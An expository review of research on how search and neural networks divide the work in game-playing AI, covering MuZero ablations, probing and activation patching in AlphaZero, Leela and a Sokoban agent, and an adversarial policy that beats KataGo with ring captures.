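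On Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in ordinary chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces hurt both sides. This evidence about search is indirect, because it comes from comparing different agents rather than removing search from one of them. The network also copied single best moves and was much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues' version, so a stronger one might adapt better.

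### Three uses of search in MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more complete ablation of MuZero on eight tasks. These were Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the video games Ms. Pacman, Hero and Minipacman, and three tasks with simulated bodies, which were swinging a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing (Humanoid).

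MuZero normally uses search for three purposes. Search produces the targets that the policy head learns from. It also chooses the actions during training, which determines what situations the network encounters. After training, it chooses the actions when the agent plays. Hamrick and colleagues built five variants that use search for only some of these purposes. Variants without full search for the targets computed them by looking only one step ahead. Variants without search for choosing actions sampled them from the priors.

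| Variant | Search sets targets | Search acts in training | Search acts in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

On this scale, 0% is an untrained network's score and 100% is full MuZero's score on the same task. Using search in both parts of training raised the median by 43.6 points. Also using it during play added another 9.7 points.

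Two tasks fell far below the median. When the agent played without search, it kept between 88% and 100% of its score on six tasks, but only 55.5% in Go and 32.6% in Acrobot. In Go, its win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 0.72 to 0.40. That is a loss of about 235 Elo points, far less than the 2,130 that AlphaGo Zero lost on the full board.

The two uses of search in training, choosing actions and setting targets, also could not replace each other. The agent scored 0 on Sokoban when search chose the actions but did not set the targets, and about 0 on Acrobot when search set the targets but did not choose the actions. A median of 67% or 68% can therefore include complete failures on particular tasks.

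Longer searches did not generally increase the small benefit of search during play. The ordinary agents used 10 to 150 passes per action, and searches that short stay close to the priors. But when Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 passes on the seven tasks other than Go, the median score at the largest budget was 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman. Deep search was often unnecessary during training too, since trees only two steps deep produced reasonably strong policies even in Go and Sokoban.

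### What goes wrong when search ignores the policy

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search of trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the priors and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search.

Sokoban has five actions, so an agent can try each one once in five passes. It then has a value for every action, yet it plays much worse than if it had followed its priors. The same thing happened when the researchers used the real game to compute the consequences of each action, so an inaccurate simulator could not be the whole cause. They concluded that the value estimates were unreliable for actions that the policy would rarely choose.

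This is plausible because the value head learns from situations that the agent reaches, and a good policy seldom reaches those that follow bad actions. Choosing the action with the highest value makes the problem worse. If four poor actions have badly estimated values, the agent needs to overrate only one of them to make a mistake. Ordinary MCTS mostly avoids these actions because their priors are low.

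The problem is not universal. In chess, AlphaZero, Leela and Leela-CF all played better when they evaluated every legal move and ignored the priors than when they played the move with the highest prior. Their value heads were evidently accurate enough on moves with low priors, at least one move ahead. How closely a network's priors and values depend on each other may therefore differ considerably between agents.

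### When the network is also the simulator

AlphaZero's controller contains the rules of chess, so it always knows what position follows a move. MuZero has no such rules inside its search. Its network learns a substitute, called a model of the environment, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
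3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns priors and a value.

The search runs the first step once, at the root, then runs the second and third steps for every new node of the tree. In Hamrick and colleagues' notation, the dynamics function is (r, s′) = g(s, a), where s is the hidden state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next hidden state. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with what happened in real episodes and what the search recommended. A hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen or board.

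In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined how accurate MuZero's learned model is. They trained agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, on Lunar Lander and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The errors grew as the sequences became longer, and they were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, since its training data contained few of those.

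For their main planning test, the researchers removed the value head from the search and estimated each new node's value by simulating random actions in the model. They ran this search with the learned priors and again with equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. With the learned priors, enough search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

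In AlphaZero, the priors save time by directing the search to promising moves. He and colleagues argue that MuZero's priors also keep the search in regions where the simulator is reliable. A wider search spends more of its passes on simulated futures that could not happen.

When Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents on new mazes, search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 passes and then made play sharply worse. Search with the real game helped more, but the agents still played far worse than ones that had trained on those mazes. Stockfish can cope with shuffled pieces partly because its search uses exact rules, whereas MuZero's search uses a learned model that may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as its policy.

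The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much search helps during play. With the value head in place, He and colleagues' agents scored substantially higher with search than without it on all three tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in Hamrick and colleagues' study may have been so close to optimal that planning could improve them only a little. Random action selection may also account for part of the gap between agents with and without search in both studies. The network-only agents sampled actions in proportion to their priors, so they occasionally took an unlikely one, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network always played the move with the highest prior.

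MuZero also weakens the readable-code view. Its controller is still ordinary code, and an engineer can log every node it visits. But each node is a list of activations, so a person can no longer follow the logged search as a line of play on a board. A researcher has to interpret the network even to learn what future the agent considered.

### Search in training and search in play

AlphaZero-style training repeatedly transfers the results of search into the network. Monroe and colleagues call this distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower one. Leela-CF's training games came from a search that examined 600 nodes per move, but its policy needs only one forward pass.

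Switching off search in a finished agent removes only the search that would have run during play. The effects of searches during training remain in the weights. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent needed search to learn the game, but search during play helped it only slightly. It scored 88.1% without search in play, while a variant trained on targets from one-step look-ahead learned nothing useful.

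An agent's reasoning can therefore take place in different parts of the system during training and play. A researcher can reasonably concentrate on the network to explain why the Sokoban agent pushes a particular box, but has to include the search that set its training targets to explain how the agent learned to solve such puzzles. In 9×9 Go, the search matters for both explanations, because the agent loses many more games without it.

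Removing search during play also does not show how the network reproduces the search's answers. The network might recognise patterns that earlier searches found to be good, or it might compute some future moves within its layers. Both would give the same rating, so telling them apart requires experiments on the network's activations.

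## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so nobody taught its network human ideas such as king safety. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned them anyway. They studied the network without the tree search to capture the intuitive side of AlphaZero's play.

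### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

The researchers treated a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Many of their concepts came from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as threats and mobility. They programmed another 116, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. They then ran the network on positions from human games, recorded the 16,384 activations after each layer, and fitted a probe:

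predicted concept = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that a good prediction reflects what the network computed rather than extra computation by the probe.

For concepts with many possible values, the score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As a control, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board input. The board contains all the information the network has, so the comparison shows which concepts the network has made easier to read.

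They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training. From about step 64,000 of the million training steps onward, a probe ten layers into the network predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, when the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Probes for threats and material differences worked best in early or middle layers and less well in later ones. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

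One concept McGrath and colleagues probed for was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probes were more accurate in later layers, and the researchers concluded that the network, not only the search, calculates at least one move ahead.

In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were largest, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to their end, so its formula doesn't have to account for a capture that is about to happen. A pass of AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that could come next. What a network needs to represent therefore depends partly on the controller it was trained with.

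McGrath and colleagues discuss several limits of probing. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept. A middling score is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the concept, the sparse probe may miss information spread over many squares, or the network may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish. It is also difficult to change one chess concept alone to test whether the network uses it, because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

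The researchers also fitted a formula that predicted the value head's output from the concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The piece values implied by the formula settled near those in chess textbooks. The formula roughly summarizes what the value head rewards, but it doesn't show how the value head computes its estimate.

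### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) both read and changed activations in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, again without its search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Information about a move tends to be at the squares involved in that move, so a researcher can look for a future move at the square where the piece will land.

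In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker network could solve and those that Leela's network got wrong, which left about 22,500. Each solution had at least three moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. They looked for a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then used activation patching, copying the activations at one square and one layer from Leela's run on the changed position into its run on the original.

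The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the correct first move. Patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged 0.55.

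Jenner and colleagues also found one route the information takes. An attention head moves information between squares, using 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, a single weight controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. Other heads have attention patterns that match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, which may help the network work out what a piece could do from its future square.

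A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Together with the patching results, this result is strong evidence that the network sometimes uses information about its own future moves.

How often the network looks ahead is unclear, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and they say they are not claiming it happens in every position. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. The filter also kept only puzzles that the network solves, which excludes cases like those of Sandmann and colleagues, in which later layers override a correct solution.

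Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is also puzzling because a conventional chess search has to consider the reply before it can evaluate the move that follows it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

### Longer lines and alternatives

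Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, and to 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Moves are counted for both sides, so the seventh is the player's own fourth, including the one about to be played.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square, and the results differed greatly between groups. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some groups and almost none in others.

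The probes became less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, accuracy was low but still better than with a randomly initialised network. The network therefore carries a little information about moves that far ahead, but not enough to show that it can reliably calculate seven moves ahead.

In the puzzles with two lines, altering the squares relevant to one line often made the network switch to the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation, as a search would. But the results depend strongly on which squares the moves share, which looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms than one general procedure. Cruz does find some shared mechanism, since the same head also matters for the fifth and seventh moves.

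### A Sokoban agent that plans without a tree search

In chess, it is hard to separate the network's look-ahead from the engine's search. Sokoban offers a simpler case. The player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns to play Sokoban by trial and error and has no tree search around it. The controller passes the board to the network and carries out the move it returns.

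A common version of DRC has three layers, which run three times before each move. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation over several moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one set of probes to predict whether, and in which direction, the agent would next push a box off each square. Another set predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both did much better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes a step was missing.

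The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box. Adding random directions of similar size worked at most 34% of the time. The agent followed the altered plan over many moves and still solved the level, so the intervention had changed its plan and not just its next move.

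Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar experiments on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to send a box in a chosen direction worked in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted success in any of the three other directions. In many of the failures, the push would have got a box stuck, and the agent avoided it.

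### What extra thinking steps do

In a *thinking step*, the network processes the same board again without its move being carried out. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of a level and found that the plan read by their probes came closer to what the agent eventually did. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps as its plan became readable in the activations.

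Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, while giving it more than 16 made its performance slightly worse. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the rest of the level.

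The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before making a push, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. The plan in its activations changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers conclude that training rewarded the habit because it lets the network finish its plan before making an irreversible move. The circling would be hard to explain without looking inside the network.

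### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In 2024 the team thought, with low confidence, that the network did not perform a search, which they defined as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They could not find any activations that represented the value of a plan. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level.

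Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, then worked out a large part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the squares of the board, and identified 59 as *path channels*, most of them tied to a single direction. A high number at a square in a channel for "right" means that a box or the agent will move right from that square, so researchers can read the plan directly, without a probe.

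The network builds it in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. *Starting.* The first layers activate the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. *Extending.* Learned filters lengthen each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Filters that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it is blocked.
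3. *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along a path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. *Choosing.* When several directions are active at one square, they suppress each other until the strongest remains.

To test this account, the researchers erased the information that the path channels carried over from the previous move. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels caused a drop of 41.3%, so the greater number of path channels explains only part of the difference. The researchers also found the same kinds of filters in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

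The mechanism explains why the agent prefers short routes. The agent usually chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the route then suppresses the alternatives. The network does not seem to store the length or cost of each route, even though the agent lost 0.1 points per step during training. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

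These results make the 2024 conclusion about search look too simple. Two routes can be active at once, and the network selects between them using the strength of their activations rather than a separate estimate of each plan's value. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these activations as a kind of learned value function and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a system that pursues learned goals through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how loosely one defines a value. Researchers still have no clear interpretation of 21 of the channels.

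### Concepts taken from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used both AlphaZero's network and its search to look for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They wanted to teach these ideas to grandmasters.

In an appendix to one paper, researchers compare AlphaZero with a human player. A person notices the important features of a position, picks a few candidate moves and calculates what follows from each. In AlphaZero, the network does the first two and the tree search does the calculation. The researchers argue that a method for explaining AlphaZero's play should cover both parts, because some positions, such as sharp attacks, cannot be judged from general principles. The comparison is a useful description of how the work is divided, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

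Their method starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. For each position they ran the tree search and took the line it preferred, along with lines it had examined and rejected. A rejected line had to have a clearly lower value or clearly fewer visits. They then ran every position in these lines through the network and looked for a direction v in its activations that separated the two:

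v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth

Here z⁺ is the activations on the preferred line, and z⁻ is those on a rejected line at the same depth. Among the directions that satisfy the inequality, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. It also needs a minimum gap between the two sides, because a direction of all zeros would otherwise satisfy the inequality. If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

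The direction may represent the reason the search chose one line over another. This assumes that a single idea accounts for the choice and that the network represents it linearly. Schut and colleagues checked the method on known concepts. At the layer they mainly used, the inequalities held in 99% of new examples for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for the terms in Stockfish's evaluation.

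Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

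The novelty filter used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main patterns in the network's activations on each set. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always better, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some human players may still know it.

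### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four elite grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some lines from its search. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

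| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. All four saw AlphaZero's lines, so there is no comparison group for measuring the gain from practice alone, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The results are encouraging evidence that strong players can learn something from this material, but there are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

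One puzzle shows what the search contributes. White can develop a bishop to e3 at once, which is the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move matters several moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen. If the pawn is on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but otherwise the same sacrifice loses.

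Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players also use bishop moves to provoke weaknesses. The queen sacrifice was the surprising part, and the grandmaster needed to see the sequence of moves to understand the bishop move. The researchers used a concept's direction in the activations to select the puzzles, but the players never saw that direction. The explanations came from the search tree.

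The study also does not show that a concept caused the full engine's choice. The researchers strengthened known strategic concepts in the activations and found that the policy head solved more puzzles on those themes. They did not report running the search with the altered activations to see whether the engine's final move changed.

### How far the findings apply to full engines

These studies differ in what part of the agent they examined and what effect they measured.

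| Study | Part examined | Effect of changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Shared layers and value output | Not tested |
| Jenner and colleagues, Cruz | Policy network | Probability of the best move |
| Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Whole network, which chooses the move directly | The agent's actions |
| Schut and colleagues | Network and search tree | The policy head's preferred move |

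Only the Sokoban experiments changed the network and observed what the complete agent did. That was easy because the controller carries out the network's move. In a chess engine, the search may undo the effect of changing the network.

The formula for visit shares gives an idea of how quickly search can overcome a lowered prior. In the earlier worked example, the better of two moves is worth 0.3 more. If both priors are 0.5, the search visits the better move more often from the start. If a patch like Jenner and colleagues' cuts that move's prior to 0.13, it gets fewer visits at first but overtakes the other move after about 50 visits. An engine that makes 800 passes would play the same move with or without the patch.

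This calculation assumes that the patch affects only the network's pass on the current position. The engine runs the same network throughout the tree, so the network's internal look-ahead may matter much more in the full search. If the policy head finds a three-move combination in a position five moves deep, it directs the engine towards a line eight moves long. Look-ahead inside the network would then extend the search instead of duplicating it.

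Patching is hard to apply to a whole search tree because every position would need its own altered version. Disabling the attention head in layer 12 during every pass would be simpler. Matches between the normal engine and the altered one would then show how much the head contributes to play, though disabling it might also disrupt its other functions.

A larger gap is that the patching experiments in chess measured only the policy's output, although a long search depends mostly on the value head's estimates. In AlphaZero's design, the value head shares most of its layers with the policy head, so it may have access to the same information about future moves, but this does not show that it uses that information.

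The positions studied also differ from those in a search tree. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, and Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that the network already solves. A search tree contains many positions that follow from poor moves, and a mechanism found in ordinary positions may work less well there, as Hamrick and colleagues found with MuZero's value estimates. To explain why an engine rejected a tempting move, a researcher would need to study the value head on the positions that led the search to reject it.

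## Network errors that search corrects and errors that it keeps

If an engine's network misjudges the current position, the search may *correct* the mistake by examining the moves that follow. But if the network repeats the mistake throughout the search tree, the search *inherits* it and the engine still plays the wrong move. Experiments on the chess engine Leela and the Go engine KataGo provide a clear example of each.

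### Winning moves that Leela's last layers drop

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead, and examines whether the network plays the move that its look-ahead finds.

The researchers adapted the logit lens to follow the choice of move through the network. The usual version does not suit Leela's network, which rescales its residual stream after every attention and feed-forward step, so an early layer's activations are not in the right form for the final output step. For each of the 15 layers, they set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero but kept the rescaling. They then passed the activations of all 64 squares to the policy head, which gave a probability for every legal move.

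The moves improve in later layers of the network. A player that always chose the move with the highest probability at a given layer had an Elo rating of 609 using the first layer, 1,670 using the second-to-last, and 2,268 using the last. But the improvement is far from steady. The ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about the twelfth layer, and the right move can rank first in one layer and then drop in a later one.

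Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the winning first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the last. They applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to find the player's later moves after the first was played. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network's final choice is instead a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

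The network has so many layers that the right move could rank first at one of them by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the square of the player's next move still had a much larger effect than patching other squares. A probe identified that future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

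The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The researchers cut the single attention weight in layer 12 that carries information from the future move's square to the first move's square, and the right move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles. When they also cut the matching weight in a head one layer later, it lost first place in 44.4%. Cutting only the other 4,095 weights in the layer 12 head displaced it in 9.8%.

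These percentages are lower bounds because the information can take other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead produced many of the dropped solutions. For the rest, an earlier layer may have ranked the right move first for a simpler reason, such as a general preference for checks.

### Steering the network away from safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step alone moves it out of first place.

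To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each concept c and each layer, they computed

Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p(m) is the layer's probability for move m. The sum is the change in the concept to expect from a move chosen with those probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Their preference for making threats declined.

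The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the size of the shift on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

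This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. But the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved, so part of its effect must be a general shift towards attacking moves, which suits puzzles, rather than recovering solutions the network had already found. The push also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues cannot yet explain in detail how the last layer implements the preference.

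### What Leela's search does with the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues next ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles, limiting the search tree to different numbers of nodes, or positions. They also built a second version whose policy head reads the second-to-last layer, while its value head still uses the whole network. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each engine played the winning first move.

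| Nodes | Normal engine | Policy from second-to-last layer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 43.7 |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 21.6 |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 8.1 |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 2.8 |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 0.8 |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 0.2 |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal engine scores 0% by definition. Searching eight nodes corrects more than half of the errors, and searching 2,048 corrects almost all of them.

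The last column measures how much the final layer's influence on the policy affects the engine's play. Removing that influence lets the engine correct the error with less search, but the benefit almost disappears in a long search. An exact account of why the last layer drops the winning move would explain the raw network's play in these puzzles, but it would predict the wrong move for an engine with 800 nodes about 98% of the time.

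The search succeeds largely because the value head, applied one move later, identifies the winning move more reliably than the policy head does. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after the policy's top move. The network therefore contains the information needed to choose correctly, but its policy output does not reflect it.

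On average, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning from the puzzle position and a 75.6% chance after the winning move. It detects the win only after the controller makes that move and calls the network again. Some of the corrections may come more from the rules of chess than from the value head, because 45.6% of the solutions end in checkmate, which the controller scores from the rules. The experiment does not separate the two.

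When the researchers ran the search used in Leela's training on the same puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the policy to play that move, but they probably never occurred in training. A preference for safe moves is sensible in most games, and the network seems to have carried it over to positions where it is wrong.

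The 99.1% figure is weak evidence of how often search corrects Leela's network in a real game, because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that the network gets wrong. Their results on the less selective set of 10,000 imply that roughly 450 were forgotten, but that set also consists of puzzles rather than ordinary positions. Overall, the last layer does much more good than harm. The engine that bypasses it solves only 76.7% of the normally solved puzzles with one node, but 98.6% with eight.

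### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. KataGo is an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

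Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker plays at a beginner's level and loses to human amateurs.

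Its one strategy for beating KataGo is to lure it into building a large group that loops around and connects to itself, then slowly surround the ring and capture it. In one game that an expert on the team analysed, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves to save the group, but KataGo did not play them.

The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it made ten million. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware. The first two results are for a version of KataGo with an extra rule about passing, but the rule made little difference to this attack, which won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without it.

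Wang and colleagues added the extra rule to counter an earlier attacker, which had won 99.9% of games against the raw network by tricking it into passing too soon. Under the scoring rules in use, the game then ended with the attacker ahead. The new rule, written into the controller, let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test. A little readable code stopped the network's error from losing games without changing the network, but no comparably simple rule is available for the rings.

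### What changes inside KataGo's network when a ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misjudgement by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring but barely affects the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. KataGo's network still evaluates the two positions very differently.

At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on ring positions. They showed no unusual change in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions.

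The evidence connects the channels to rings but does not show that the channels cause the error. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo then saved its group. They found that the original and retrained networks begin to diverge clearly around layer 21, so layer 26 may carry the results of a mistake made in an earlier layer.

In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a large ring, the count could go round repeatedly and include the same liberties two or three times, which would make a dying group look safe. A correct method would be harder to learn, and large rings are so rare in KataGo's training games that learning it would bring little benefit. This explanation fits the behaviour well, but nobody has traced such a count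 through the network.

### Why more search helps KataGo so little

KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a losing game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Until the search reaches positions near the capture, almost every value it averages is too high, so averaging cannot cancel the error.

The search is also unlikely to explore the moves that lead to the capture. If all the moves in a position seem equally good, the formula for visit shares from the section on tree search reduces to the prior, so the search distributes its visits according to the policy head. Suppose the capture requires a particular sequence of six moves, counting both players' moves, and each has a prior of 0.2. Only about one visit in 15,625 follows the whole sequence. For eight moves, it is about one in 390,625.

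These priors are invented, and a real search would send more visits down the line once it had found the capture. But Wang and colleagues measured a similar lengthening in real games, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of its ring. The average was 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the attacker beat searches of 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when the final version beat searches of ten million. The final version had trained against longer searches and apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to complete.

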